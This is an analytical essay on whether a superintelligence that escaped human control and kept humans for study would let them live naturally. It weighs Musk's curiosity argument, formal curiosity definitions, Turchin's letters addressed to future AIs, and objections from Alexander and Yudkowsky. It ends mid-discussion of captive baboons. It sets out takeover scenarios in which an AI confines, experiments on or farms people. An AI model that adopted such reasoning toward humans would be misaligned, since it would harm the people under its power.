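# Whether an AI that kept humans as a source of data would need to let them live naturally

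## The argument that an AI would keep humans in order to study them

Some people who expect artificial intelligence (AI) to escape human control still expect it to leave humans alive, because humans are worth studying. The best-known defender of this idea is Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI in 2023 and has since treated an AI's curiosity about humans as a safety measure. If he is right, humans might survive even if a powerful AI had no goodwill towards them, but they might not live well, freely or in any way they would recognise. People keep or protect some animals partly to learn from them, and those animals live in very different conditions. Laboratories keep mice in cages and zoos keep giraffes in enclosures, while field biologists watch chimpanzees in forests and try not to interfere.

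An AI that kept humans in order to study them would decide the conditions in which they live. It might have to allow them roughly normal lives, because people it interfered with would only show it how people behave under interference. Or it might prefer controlled conditions, since experiments can answer questions that observation cannot. Humans could survive in either case, so predicting their survival does not settle how they would live.

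A superintelligence is an AI that far outperforms the best human minds at practically every intellectual task, including science and strategy. An AI is misaligned when its goals differ from the ones its makers intended, or from what is good for people. An AI can be misaligned without being malicious. For example, a machine whose only goal is to compute digits of pi might dismantle a city for the metal.

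Philosophers also distinguish terminal value, which a thing has for its own sake, from instrumental value, which it has as a means to something else. For most people, happiness has terminal value and a bus ticket has instrumental value. A keeper that wants humans only for study values them instrumentally, even if it loves knowledge for its own sake. Similarly, a butterfly collector may have a lifelong passion for butterflies and still pin them to a board. Instrumental value also disappears once the agent has what it wanted or finds an easier way to get it.

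### Musk's claim and its later versions

Musk presented xAI in July 2023. At an online audio event that month, he called an AI that tries to understand the universe the best idea he had for AI safety, because "humanity is just much more interesting than not-humanity", Dezeen reported, citing Reuters. He preferred this to explicitly programming morality into AI, according to NBC San Diego. Two days later he made the same case, Shin (2023) reported in Fortune in *Elon Musk wants to create a superintelligent A.I.*, arguing that a superintelligence would probably find humanity more interesting than all the other planets, moons and asteroids of the solar system together. Shin notes that Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike of OpenAI had written earlier that month that they had no solution for steering or controlling a superintelligence. Musk's proposal avoids that difficulty, because an AI with the right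 sort of curiosity would need less steering.

This version only compares humanity with its absence, and ten thousand people in a sealed compound are also more interesting than an empty rock. Shin made a similar point with "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream", a 1967 short story in which a computer destroys humanity except for five people, whom it finds interesting enough to keep and tortures forever.

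Musk gave a much fuller version in February 2026, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and his co-host John Collison. He started from xAI's mission, which is to understand the universe. He argued that understanding takes curiosity, and that a mind curious about everything would also want to know where humanity will go, so it would care about carrying humanity into the future. Patel replied that humans try to understand the universe too, yet they are not expanding the chimpanzees' range. Musk said that people have made protected zones for chimpanzees, although they could have exterminated them. Patel then asked why an AI would not prefer robots of its own, or whatever it could turn humans into. Musk answered that by getting rid of humanity, the AI would gain a minuscule number of extra robots, all identical, and would lose "the information associated with humanity" and the chance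 to see how humanity might evolve.

Here the AI's interest has shifted from humanity's presence to humanity's future. This brings the claim closer to one about how people would live, because an AI that dictated humanity's development would learn little about where humanity would go by itself. Musk does not draw this inference when Patel questions him, but he needs something like it to argue that an AI's curiosity would protect more than people's bare survival. He also acknowledges that humans will not control something vastly more intelligent than they are, that his expectations are "only probabilities", and that an AI may fail to keep to its mission.

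His argument also appeals to values other than curiosity. He speaks of AI "with the right values", and he intends to urge Grok, xAI's chatbot, to expand human consciousness. An AI that looks after humans because its makers taught it to would be a success of alignment, but it would be little evidence of how an AI without goodwill would treat the humans it kept.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, objects that Musk compares humanity only with trivial alternatives such as rocks and identical robots. An AI that wanted interesting things to look at would search for the most interesting use of its resources. If it likes variety, it can build robots that differ from one another. It might also rework humanity to be as interesting as possible, and Mowshowitz doubts that people would enjoy the result. He adds that if the AI wants to understand where humanity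 will go, the question is easiest to answer when the answer is "nowhere". The objection seriously weakens the inference that an AI would leave humans alone because they are more interesting than rocks. It does not show that a keeper would learn more by interfering, which depends on what the keeper wants to know.

Musk returned to the subject in July 2026, when he told The Economist only that he thought a maximally truth-seeking and curious AI would foster humanity, according to Cockatoo's machine transcript. He said more to the biographer Walter Isaacson, whose podcast *The Builders* broadcast their conversation on 20 October. In the edited Chinese version by the news site Huxiu (虎嗅网), *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), a curious agent regards human civilisation as a valuable sample of evolution, and a humanity on several planets has far more research value than a dead universe. This wording would support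 the argument because it treats humans as specimens, but it may be the editor's. Two other Chinese accounts of the interview, 凤凰网's *马斯克发出惊人预言* (2026) and 华尔街见闻's *马斯克：人类在ASI面前是黑猩猩，未来所有钱和工作都将清零！*, say more plainly that a curious AI would want humanity to continue, or would protect it to see what it becomes.

In all three accounts, Musk also says that a superintelligence would probably not care to rule humans, just as people do not manage the daily lives of chimpanzees in the forest. This comparison supports a different conclusion, because an AI that leaves humans alone out of indifference has no reason to spare the land they live on once it has a use for it. Musk used the apes as a warning in an earlier interview, Axios' *Elon Musk*, where he said that Homo sapiens, having become smarter than the other primates, "pushed all the other ones into a very small habitat".

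By December, Musk wanted AI to have values besides curiosity. Freedom Bunker's *Elon Musk Makes Unsettling Prediction About The Future Of God* (2026) quotes him, from an interview with Tablet magazine, as hoping to "imbue AI with" American values such as freedom of action and freedom of thought. This seems to conflict with his reluctance in 2023 to program morality into a machine.

### The argument in steps

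Musk gets from curiosity to survival in a sentence or two. To get from there to lives that humans might want to lead, the argument needs more:

1. The AI values information about humans.
2. Living humans are the best source of that information.
3. Humans are informative only if they live naturally.
4. All of this stays true for a long time.

So the AI lets humans live naturally.

Whether premise 1 holds depends on what kinds of information humans could supply. Contributors to the web forum LessWrong discussed this question in 2012, and the essayist Scott Alexander later took it up in a reply to Musk. The information must also be worth the land, energy and matter needed to keep humans, and Musk's remark about the few extra robots bears on this condition. Even if the information is worth those resources, an AI might find it worthwhile to keep eight billion humans or only a few thousand.

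Premise 2 has to hold against two alternatives to keeping people alive, recordings and simulations. A recording is a stored description of people or their behaviour, anything from video to a full brain scan, that is not being run. A simulation is a running model that produces human-like behaviour. The post "AI Needs Us?" is relevant to whether a simulation could replace living people. If either alternative served the AI as well as living people do and used fewer resources, the AI's interest in human data would no longer give it a reason to keep anyone alive.

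Two ideas in the human sciences support the claim that humans are informative only if they live naturally. Ecological validity is the extent to which a study's findings hold in the settings where the behaviour ordinarily occurs, and captivity may ruin it. Observer effects are changes in behaviour caused by observation or by the subjects' knowledge of it. The case for experiments counts against the claim, because it suggests that humans can also be informative when they do not live naturally. If natural lives were necessary for answering some questions about humans and useless for others, a keeper with both sorts of question would leave some people alone and experiment on the rest. The conclusion that the AI would need to let humans live naturally would then hold only for the people left alone.

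Premise 4 depends on how much data would be enough. Each further century of watching humans may teach the AI less than the one before, and an AI that values them only as a source of data would eventually have little reason to keep watching.

Someone could accept all four premises and still find little reassurance in the conclusion. An AI that must not interfere with the humans it keeps also must not cure them, so the quality of a natural life needs to be examined separately.

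### Three senses of "natural life"

The word "naturally" can mean at least three things, and a keeper could provide any one of them without the others.

A life is undisturbed if nobody interferes with it from outside. Suppose a ship ran aground on a frozen island with a thousand people aboard, and the captain made himself dictator and decided who worked, who ate and who married whom. If the AI only watched, the islanders' lives would be undisturbed in this sense, but those lives would resemble very little that humans have known before, and hardly anyone on the island would have chosen them.

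A life is representative if it is like the lives humans led before the keeper took over. A keeper could copy an ordinary town of 2020 and assign every resident a job, a spouse and an illness so that the totals matched the old statistics. The town would look typical when compared with the records, even though its residents had chosen nothing and the keeper interfered with them every day.

A life is self-directed if the person living it chooses it. Suppose the inhabitants of a city ask the keeper for bodies that do not age, an end to work and a new sea to sail on, and the keeper supplies all this and goes on remaking their world whenever they ask. They direct their own lives, but those lives are unlike any that came before, and the keeper is involved in everything. Musk seems to picture a good outcome this way. He told Patel that the closest thing to it is probably the Culture, the society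 in Iain Banks's novels where people live in abundance alongside machines far cleverer than they are.

The argument is valid only if "naturally" means the same thing in premise 3 and in the conclusion. A researcher has reason to keep subjects' lives undisturbed or representative, but has reason to let subjects direct their own lives only to the extent that the researcher wants to know what people choose. Most people who hear that an AI would let them live naturally probably hope to direct their own lives, so they could easily accept the premise in one sense and take comfort from the conclusion in another.

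Keeping people's lives undisturbed can also conflict with keeping them representative. People who are left alone invent things, move about and change their customs. An AI that wanted to preserve early twenty-first-century life for study would have to prevent such changes, which would require large-scale interference. Musk says a curious AI would want to see how humanity develops. That aim favours undisturbed lives and gives no reason to keep people living as they did before.

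### Watching and intervening

An AI that left the humans it kept undisturbed could learn about them only from observational data, which are records of what happens when the investigator changes nothing. It could not use interventions, which are changes that the investigator imposes to see what follows.

Suppose a keeper's records show that people who sleep little fall ill more often. Short sleep may cause illness, illness may shorten sleep, or long working hours may cause both. In the last case, working hours are a confounder, a factor that influences both the supposed cause and the supposed effect and can make them look connected. If the keeper has a record of everyone's hours, it can compare people who work equally long. But collecting more of the same data will not correct the error if the keeper has overlooked working hours.

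The keeper can avoid this problem by intervening. Suppose it picks half the population at random and wakes them at four every morning. Because the choice is random, the two halves will on average have similar working hours and health before the waking starts, even if the keeper never considered working hours. If the woken half then falls ill more often, by a margin too large to be explained by chance, the waking is the cause.

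An AI that woke people at night to study how this affected their health would be disturbing their lives without asking them. If it wanted to know how often humans fall ill when left alone, waking them would distort the result. To study both, it could wake the people in one town and leave those in another undisturbed.

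## What an AI might want to learn from humans

Whether the keeper would leave either town undisturbed depends on what it wants to find out. Some writers expect an AI to be simply curious about humans. Others think data about humans would help it predict aliens, train better models or meet needs it cannot foresee. These motives call for different kinds of information, so people would live differently under each.

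### Curiosity as a terminal goal

Musk's curious AI would value knowledge for its own sake. Computer scientists have tried to define such curiosity precisely enough to build it into a machine, and their definitions lead to different behaviour.

Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, defines curiosity in terms of data compression. His agent stores everything it observes and searches for regularities that let it describe the same history in fewer bits. Newton's law of gravity is such a regularity, because one short formula shortens the description of a great many falling apples. The agent's reward is the number of bits it saves by improving its description:

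reward = bits needed before the improvement − bits needed after it

Schmidhuber equates interestingness with the steepness of the learning curve. Suppose a keeper has a million bits of records about a city. It notices that most residents work on weekdays and rest at weekends, which shortens the description to 700,000 bits and earns a reward of 300,000. Later it works out when the public holidays fall and saves another 5,000 bits. Once it has found every regularity it can, the reward drops to zero, even though people still live in the city. An agent gets bored in a dark room because it soon predicts everything it sees, and in front of white noise because it never gets better at predicting it.

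This agent would stay interested in humans only while they kept producing patterns that it could find but had not yet found. Free people might do that for a long time, since they invent languages, religions and games. But the agent also chooses its actions to maximise the same reward, and Schmidhuber expects it to look for ways of "finding or creating" new regularities. If it had learned all it could from the people in a quiet town, it could move them to a desert and see what they did there. It could also stop studying humans and study octopuses instead, because his agent loses interest in anything that takes more effort to understand than the alternatives.

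*Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (Orseau, 2011) proposes a different sort of curious agent, which needs no teacher and whose only goal is to explore its world entirely. The agent starts with many hypotheses about how the world works, gives each one a probability and revises the probabilities as it observes. Jan Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), describes two versions of this agent.

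The entropy-seeking agent maximises surprise. The surprise of an observation, in bits, is −log₂ p, where p is the probability the agent gave it beforehand. An observation with a probability of one half has one bit of surprise, and one with a probability of one eighth has three.

The information-seeking agent maximises information gain, which is its uncertainty before an observation minus its uncertainty afterwards. Its uncertainty is the entropy of its beliefs, −Σ w log₂ w, where w is the probability it assigns to each hypothesis.

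The difference matters when chance is involved. Suppose each agent watches a man toss a coin that it already knows to be fair. Every toss carries one bit of surprise, so the entropy-seeking agent could satisfy its goal by watching him forever. The information-seeking agent gains nothing, because no toss changes its beliefs.

Now suppose the agent does not know whether the man drinks tea on nine mornings out of ten or on only one, and thinks both equally likely. On the first morning he drinks tea. This again gives the agent one bit of surprise, but its uncertainty about his habits also falls from 1 bit to 0.47, so it gains 0.53 bits of information. After a few weeks it is almost certain of his habits, and the information-seeking agent has no more reason to watch him at breakfast. The entropy-seeking agent still gets about 0.47 bits of surprise each morning on average, although it would get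 more from the coin.

Orseau told Muehlhauser (2013), in *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, that his first agent "may stare at a detuned TV screen forever", because it treated noise as information. Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, replaced it with an information-seeking agent that does not make this mistake. Orseau thought the new agent would probably not spend too long on one source of information, and might explore elsewhere before coming back.

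Engineers call this weakness the noisy-TV problem. In an experiment in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), researchers put a television in a virtual maze and let a curious agent change the channel. The television drastically slowed learning, though some agents still learned to reach the goal with enough time. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) explains that such agents confuse uncertainty that more data would reduce to nothing with randomness that no amount of data can remove.

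Rewarding an agent for getting better at prediction partly solves the problem. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) tested a simple version, which rewarded the improvement made at each step, in a partly random world. The agent's final average prediction error was 2.94, higher than the 2.35 of an agent that moved at random. More careful versions did better. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026) describes the field's general shift from rewarding "what surprises the agent" to rewarding "what the agent is coming to understand".

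These are small agents in toy worlds, and a superintelligence might not resemble any of them. But if it did have the better kind of curiosity, one of Orseau's remarks would count in favour of letting people live naturally. He told Muehlhauser that an agent cannot fake knowledge by manipulating its environment, because it already knows what it would put there. By the same reasoning, an AI that decided everything people did would learn little from watching them. Orseau was describing his own agent, so applying his remark to an AI that keeps humans is an inference, and it gives the AI a reason only to avoid dictating what people do. The AI could still learn from flooding a valley to see where the inhabitants go, because it would not know the answer in advance.

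Curiosity also would not keep an AI focused on humans. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) describes a "curse of curiosity". The amount of information needed to identify an environment is usually intractably large or even infinite, so an agent that wants all of it may spend its whole life on irrelevant facts. A curious AI would consider no fact irrelevant, so humans would compete for its attention with everything else it could study, including beetles, galaxies and unproved theorems.

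### Alexander's objections to a curious AI

Scott Alexander replied to Musk within days, in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023). He observes that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, and that this is usually bad for the flies. An AI might find human suffering more interesting than human flourishing, or it might find both interesting and make half of humanity suffer as a control group for the other half. Or it might keep people in tanks and poke at them to see what happens.

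Alexander thinks that even an AI that wanted to see humans flourish would eventually satisfy its curiosity. Scientists have occasionally built colonies of extremely happy rats to see what would happen, but once they found out, they returned to experiments such as measuring how long rats struggle before they drown. After a thousand years of watching humans flourish, the AI might decide that intelligent lizard-people would be more interesting to study.

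He also doubts that an AI would find the same things interesting as we do. The most complex and unpredictable thing about humans might be how their fingerprints form, so the AI might grow a trillion fingers in vats. If it wanted to know the position of every atom in the solar system, it might destroy the solar system, because it could easily be certain about an empty one. If it was curious only about things that already exist, it might forbid people to have children, because they would complicate what it was studying. And if it measured interest by complexity, it might replace humans with random noise.

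Some of these outcomes depend on the wrong definition of curiosity. Orseau's later agent would not value noise, and because it values gaining knowledge, it would not empty the solar system for the sake of certainty. Orseau described a similar case to Muehlhauser, in which an agent achieves perfect prediction by jumping into a trap where every observation is the same. He said a knowledge-seeking agent would give this action no value.

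This does not help Musk much, because Alexander also objects that developers cannot choose the definition of curiosity. They can reward an AI for acting curious, and it may explore Mayan ruins and the moons of Neptune as they hoped, but several definitions would produce this behaviour and they would not know which one they had instilled. Alexander calls his scenarios a bit overdramatic, which is certainly true of growing fingers in vats. The control group and the tanks are more serious possibilities, because an agent with exactly the right sort of curiosity could learn from both.

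### The AI's own origins and possible aliens

An AI without curiosity might still study humans because the results helped it with something else. Contributors to LessWrong debated this in 2012, after one of them asked for examples of the claim that AI will spare humans because it needs them. The examples were for a survey that Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) published as *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*.

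One contributor argued that an AI spreading through space may meet aliens, who could be dangerous. To work out what they might be like, it would study its own origins, which means studying humans. It would therefore preserve its history, run simulations of it and probably keep humans as objects of study. The contributor thought this would apply even to an AI that wanted only gold atoms, though not to all superintelligences, or even to 99 per cent of those that people are likely to build.

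Another contributor accepted the motive but expected an interstellar civilisation to devote only a tiny share of its resources to it, because modelling aliens would bring diminishing returns. The same contributor pointed out that the motive would not protect anyone's quality of life. A third thought one generation of living humans would provide more than enough data. The defender replied that learning all there was to learn from humans might take billions of years.

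The most damaging reply was that even if humans were an inexhaustible source of data, studying them would still have to be a better use of the AI's resources than anything else it could do. The critic listed several alternatives. If AIs tend to replace the species that build them, other AIs are better evidence about aliens than humans are. They are also more diverse, and studying them takes fewer resources because they exist anyway. The AI could test hypotheses on made-to-order life forms, whereas human history happened only once. It could learn as much about biological evolution from animals as from humans, and experiments on how intelligence evolves might be more useful than studying a species that is already intelligent. If it did need humans, it could raise some and put them through many different scenarios.

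The defender answered that lost history cannot be replaced, and that an AI that studied only non-human life would miss some of the most interesting parts of its own history. The defender was mostly fine with experiments that created living humans.

I would say the critic wins, as far as living people are concerned.

The irreplaceable facts about how humans came to build AI are historical, and an AI can archive them without keeping anyone alive. Living people would be useful as witnesses for a few decades. After that, they would mainly be useful for re-enactments, in which the AI lets a human society develop towards AI again and watches which AI the society builds.

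Nobody in the discussion describes what such a re-enactment would require of the people in it, but some requirements seem to follow. Their lives would have to be typical of the time before AI, including its jobs, wars and diseases. They also could not know about the keeper, because people who knew that a superintelligence ruled them would no longer be in the position of a species about to build its first one. Within those limits, the keeper would have good reason to leave them undisturbed until they had built their AI and answered the question, but no reason to let them continue after that.

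*Message to Any Future AI* (Turchin, 2021) tells a future AI that it may need humans to simulate the human past. The AI could use such simulations to estimate how likely its own development was and what kinds of alien AI to expect. It could also use them to work on the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no aliens when the universe seems to have room for many. Turchin warns that killing humanity early on might make the simulations harder to run.

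Turchin and the economist James Miller wrote another letter, *Dear Paperclip Maximizer, Please Don't Turn Off the Simulation*, to an AI that they suspect is already running our world as a simulation. They suppose that this AI wants only paperclips and is cataloguing the superintelligences that species like ours create, so that it knows what it may meet in space. They ask it to keep the simulation going and to improve human minds as far as it considers safe. In return, humans could look for its blind spots and for weaknesses in its plans, and give it practice in diplomacy.

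The two halves of this request conflict, because an AI that wants to know what ordinary humans build cannot first make them much cleverer. A reader of the letter similarly argued that the AI could grant favours only where they would not distort what the simulation was meant to find out. The favours would have to be historically insignificant and stay in "dark corners" that science and journalism never document. People with improved minds could be very useful as advisers, but what the AI learned from them would not show how humans behave without its help.

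### Human data for training

Today's language models learn largely from text that people wrote. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) reports that the supply of good human data has not kept pace with demand, so developers have turned to synthetic data generated by other models. But according to *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025), Shumailov and colleagues showed in 2024 that models gradually lose information about the real data when each generation learns from the output of the one before. Researchers call this model collapse.

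To see how this happens in a simple case, suppose someone measures the heights of a hundred people and fits a bell curve to them. They then draw a hundred imaginary heights from the curve, fit a new curve to those, and repeat. A small sample usually misses the very tall and the very short, so the curve tends to get narrower. If each curve's variance is the average squared distance from the sample's mean, the expected variance shrinks by one per cent a round and is about 37 per cent of the original after a hundred rounds. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) reports the mathematical result that the variance eventually converges to zero, which means the heights in the data converge on a single value.

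Real data can prevent model collapse, at least in some conditions. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) found that collapse no longer occurred when researchers added synthetic data to the original data instead of replacing it. But *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* notes that models trained on this accumulated data can end up worse than models trained only on real data, and *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* cites work in which collapse persists despite mixing, or in which accumulation only delays it. Better training methods also reduce the problem. The method in *ForTIFAI* (2025) makes the model ignore words it already predicts with high confidence, and tolerates over 2.3 times more synthetic data before collapse begins.

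*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) still describes collapse as inevitable for models trained on synthetic data alone, and a high enough share of real data as critical for stability. The need for real data is fairly well established, but it is less clear how much a model needs and whether the data have to be new. If the original data are enough, an AI that kept humans for data would only need an archive, but it might need people if it had to keep adding new data, as some of the work cited in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* recommends.

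However, model collapse gives an AI a reason to keep humans only if it already has some use for an accurate and up-to-date model of them. "Real" data are data from whatever the model is supposed to describe, so an AI that models galaxies can collect them with a telescope and doesn't need data from humans. None of these papers considers an AI that has humans in its power, so applying their results to that case is an inference.

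In 2023 Miller and three co-authors published an open letter offering a future superintelligence a bargain. They write that most humans would happily keep generating training data if they could live in an environment at least as good as the one they had then. The offer is sensible, but the AI could simply compel people to produce data, so it would have a selfish reason to provide good conditions only if they led to better data.

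An AI that kept humans as a source of data might need to let them live naturally to some extent, because people kept in cells would write mostly about life in cells. If it wanted to know how people talk about weddings, football or bad landlords, it would have to let them experience those things. It would want people to lead varied and roughly representative lives, with enough self-direction to have something of their own to say. It would have no particular reason to make them happy, since people also write a great deal when they are miserable.

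### Uses the AI has not thought of yet

An AI that sees no use for humans now might still keep them in case it finds one later. Economists call the benefit of keeping such a choice open "option value". Turchin argues that an AI can always change its mind after sparing humanity, but not after exterminating it. According to the 2023 open letter, an AI that plans to turn whole planets into computers should expect to know much more later, and so should wait.

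This argument gets weaker as the AI learns. One reader, answering the open letter in the role of the AI, wrote that it would probably keep humans in some form for a while, since this would take comparatively few resources. But its top priority would be to work out its strategy, and once it had done so, its uncertainty would no longer protect anyone.

Keeping humans alive could take only a small share of an AI's resources. Turchin allows ten tons of material per person, and calculates that a space station of about 100 billion tons could hold all of humanity. The Earth weighs some sixty billion times as much. A small group of people would need a base of a few thousand tons at most, and information about humans would fit into a few milligrams of storage. But the low figures for keeping people alive assume they live in a space station. Turchin describes preserving the whole Earth as the most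 resource-intensive strategy in the AI's early stages. He recommends it anyway, partly because such an unusual planet may have informational value of its own.

An AI that does not know what it will want to ask also does not know which parts of human life it will need. This is a reason to avoid irreversible losses, such as the death of a language's last speaker, but a poor reason to let people live freely, because the AI could store whatever it might need. Turchin concedes this when he asks an AI that has to kill humanity to do so reversibly, by freezing people's brains or at least scanning them, so that it can bring them back if it needs them.

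He also suggests that the AI could trade information about humans with alien AIs, or sell the humans themselves to a benevolent AI. How people would fare depends on the customer. A benevolent AI might pay more for people who had been treated well, but a customer who only wanted to know how human kidneys work would need only data about kidneys. Miller and Turchin similarly suggest that aliens who had built an AI to protect them would judge the paperclip maximiser by its treatment of humans. But an AI that treated people well for this reason would be protecting its reputation, and people would be safer because someone else cared about them.

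### Whether something else would serve the AI better

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares doubt that any motive of this kind would keep people alive and well. In *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they give the example of an AI that values symmetry. Such an AI could rearrange the atoms of a human body into something far more symmetrical, and build factories that made symmetrical objects much faster than human civilisation does. They offer this in reply to the argument that the AI would be fond of us because our bodies are symmetrical and we make a lot of car wheels.

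They then suppose that the AI has to keep using humans for some reason. It would still not want the people alive today, since it could clone the most symmetrical person or engineer better ones. And it would not let them run around, because farms are cheaper. Humans have treated chickens this way. We have no better way to make eggs than hens, so we keep them, but we have bred them to lay faster and put many of them in terrible conditions because that is the cheapest way to get the most eggs. Even this arrangement may not last, as companies are already trying to make beef without cows.

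Yudkowsky and Soares say that all of this applies equally to an AI that values truth. They seem to be right about truth in general, because an AI that simply wants more true statements can get them from arithmetic without studying humans.

A farmer can redesign a hen and still get eggs, but an AI that wants to know how humans choose their friends cannot replace humans with a better arrangement of atoms, because it would then learn how the replacement chooses its friends. Breeding more convenient humans would have the same drawback. The first two steps of the argument therefore fail for an AI that wants facts about humans as they are now.

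The third step, from freedom to farms, may still succeed. Whether farming humans is efficient depends on how much captivity changes what the AI is trying to measure. Keeping people in a warehouse would change their friendships but not their blood groups.

A contributor to an online discussion, *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do*, offers bees as a more hopeful example than hens. Bees pollinate our crops, and that work is not easy to replace, so people have an incentive to look after them. An AI might likewise support humans for a benefit it could not easily get elsewhere. The comparison is fair, but bees pollinate by visiting flowers, so we mostly want them to do what they would do anyway. The same would be true of humans only if the AI wanted to learn about ordinary human life.

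The strength of the efficiency argument also depends on why an AI would want facts about humans. If it wants them to predict aliens, the argument applies, because humans are again only a means, and other AIs or artificial life forms may be a better one. The argument is weakest if the AI wants to understand humans themselves, either because it finds them interesting for their own sake or because it has to deal with them. Yudkowsky and Soares would say that an AI is unlikely to end up with such a specific interest, and none of the formal definitions of curiosity produces it.

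The table shows what each motive would require if an AI had it. The last column is mostly inference, since few of these writers say how the humans would live.

| Motive | Information needed | Conditions required |
|---|---|---|
| Curiosity about everything | Patterns that the AI can learn but has not learned yet, in humans or anything else | Unscripted behaviour, with experiments wherever they teach more; none once humans have become predictable or too costly to study |
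| Its own origins and possible aliens | How an evolved species comes to build AI, and which AIs it builds | Archives for the past; for re-enactments, lives representative of the time before AI, with no knowledge of the keeper |
| Training data | New and varied human speech, writing and behaviour, if old data are not enough | Varied, roughly representative lives, with some self-direction |
| Unknown future uses | As wide a range as possible | No irreversible losses; a small group, frozen brains or scans might be enough |
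| Trade with other civilisations | Whatever the other side lacks | Good treatment only if the other side cares about humans |
| Interest in humans as they are | Facts about existing humans | Captivity for facts that it leaves unchanged; undisturbed lives for ordinary behaviour |

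## Ecological validity and the errors that captivity produces

A keeper that wanted facts about ordinary human life would have to know which of those facts captivity changes. Biologists and psychologists have had the same problem with animals for more than a century. Some watched animals in zoos and cages, often described them accurately, and then made the serious mistake of assuming that the species behaved that way everywhere. Their mistakes are the best evidence for premise 3, that humans are informative only if they live naturally. Applying this evidence to humans kept by an AI requires inference at each step, because it comes from research on animals.

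### What ecological validity means

The psychologist Egon Brunswik coined the term "ecological validity" in the 1940s and used it narrowly, for the correlation between a perceptual cue and the thing it indicates. People do not perceive a distant object directly, but infer it from cues such as the image on the retina. *The ‘Real-World Approach’ and Its Problems* (Holleman, Hooge and colleagues, 2020) traces how the term's meaning changed.

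Suppose someone judges how far away hills are by how hazy they look. In a region where distant hills nearly always look hazier than near ones, the correlation between haze and distance might be 0.8, which makes haze a good cue, but in a region with patches of mist it might be 0.2. Ecological validity in this sense is a property of a cue in an environment, so it makes no sense to ask whether an experiment has it.

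A keeper could change such correlations without doing anything to the people directly. If it served every meal in a sealed box, people could no longer tell by smell what was for dinner. They would stop paying attention to smell, and the keeper might conclude that humans choose their food by sight.

Brunswik also proposed a method he called representative design, in which psychologists would sample situations as well as people. *Keep it real* describes his complaint that psychologists apply a double standard, sampling people in order to generalise to a population but picking the tasks and stimuli by hand.

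Some arithmetic shows why this matters. Suppose a keeper wants to know how often humans return lost money. It picks people and situations at random and tests every person in every situation. Leaving out a smaller term for chance, the variance of its estimate is

(variance between people ÷ number of people) + (variance between situations ÷ number of situations)

If the rate at which people return wallets varies between situations with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, a keeper that tests a million people with one wallet in one corridor will typically misjudge the average rate by about 20 points. Testing eight billion people in identical cells would have the same problem, because it would cover only one situation. Testing across a hundred situations would reduce the error from this variation to about two points.

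Most psychologists now say findings have ecological validity if they hold in the settings where the behaviour ordinarily occurs, a usage closer to what Brunswik wanted from representative design. External validity is broader because it also covers other people and other tasks. A study that follows Norwegian farmers through their normal week could have excellent ecological validity even if its findings didn't apply to Brazilian bankers.

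How closely a setting resembles the real one is also separate from whether people behave in it as they normally would. Jurors in a mock courtroom that looks exactly like a real one may decide differently because they know that nobody will go to prison. Pilots in a plywood cockpit know that they aren't flying, but they may still make the mistakes they make in the air.

Holleman and colleagues object that researchers seldom define ecological validity and often use the term to dismiss experiments without saying what is wrong with them. They want researchers to name the context they are interested in instead of appealing to "the real world".

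If an AI kept all living humans in enclosures, those enclosures would be the settings where human behaviour ordinarily occurs. If it only wanted to predict what its captives would do next week, it could study them there with high ecological validity. Captivity would mislead the AI only if it wanted to know about people outside captivity, such as how humans lived before it took over or how they would live if it left them alone.

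Psychologists were already arguing about captivity in 1899. Edward Thorndike had put hungry cats in boxes that opened when the cats pushed a latch, and found that they escaped faster after several trials. Wesley Mills objected that no one could expect cats in small enclosures to act naturally. Thorndike reasonably replied that Mills had called the boxes unnatural without identifying anything concrete that made them unfit. Mills could not identify such a flaw for cats, but later researchers did so for several other species.

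### Ordinary days in Kansas

One way to avoid the errors of captivity is to leave people where they are. In 1947 the psychologists Roger Barker and Herbert Wright set up a field station in Oskaloosa, a small town in Kansas. Their observers followed children and wrote down what they did, without setting them any tasks. Barker and Wright's 1951 book *One Boy's Day* records a seven-year-old's day from the time he woke up until he went to sleep.

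Barker believed that a laboratory could never reproduce how often, how long and how intensely some important things happen to people. He also came to think that a child's location often predicted behaviour better than the child's personality. The same boy would be loud at a basketball game and quiet in an arithmetic lesson.

Barker called such places behaviour settings. As Holleman and colleagues explain, a behaviour setting has boundaries in space and time, such as a door and opening hours, and most of the people inside it do much the same thing, as shoppers do in a supermarket. A group of people creates the setting by acting together, so a keeper could not preserve it by keeping individuals. A supermarket needs cashiers, lorry drivers and farmers, so a keeper that wanted to know how humans shop would have to keep a fair part of an economy running.

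Barker's children led undisturbed lives, except that adults followed them and took notes. Their lives were also representative, at least of childhood in small Kansas towns. Other researchers drew wrong conclusions from animals whose lives were disturbed, unrepresentative, or both.

### Baboons and wolves

In 1925 London Zoo released about a hundred hamadryas baboons onto Monkey Hill, an oval rock enclosure a hundred feet long and sixty feet wide, which left each animal a little over four square metres. According to the website Priceonomics, the zoo had wanted only males, but the shipment included six females. In 1927 the zoo added thirty more females and five adolescent males.

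The anatomist Solly Zuckerman studied the colony in detail in 1929 and 1930. *War on fear* recounts that his job at the zoo was mainly to find out why its primates had died. Russell and Russell (1968) summarise what he saw. Food was plentiful, yet the strongest baboons crammed their cheeks with fruit while the others did not dare to approach, and mothers snatched food from their own babies. Of 33 females that died, 30 died from fights, half of them in little more than a month. Violence killed 8 of 61 males, though disease was also a serious cause of death. Autopsies of five young baboons born in the colony showed that all five had died of wounds.

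Zuckerman's 1932 book influenced primate research for decades. He argued that permanent sexual attraction holds monkey societies together. Other scientists concluded that monkeys, or at least baboons, are violent by nature. Russell and Russell think these scientists ignored the cautions scattered through his book.

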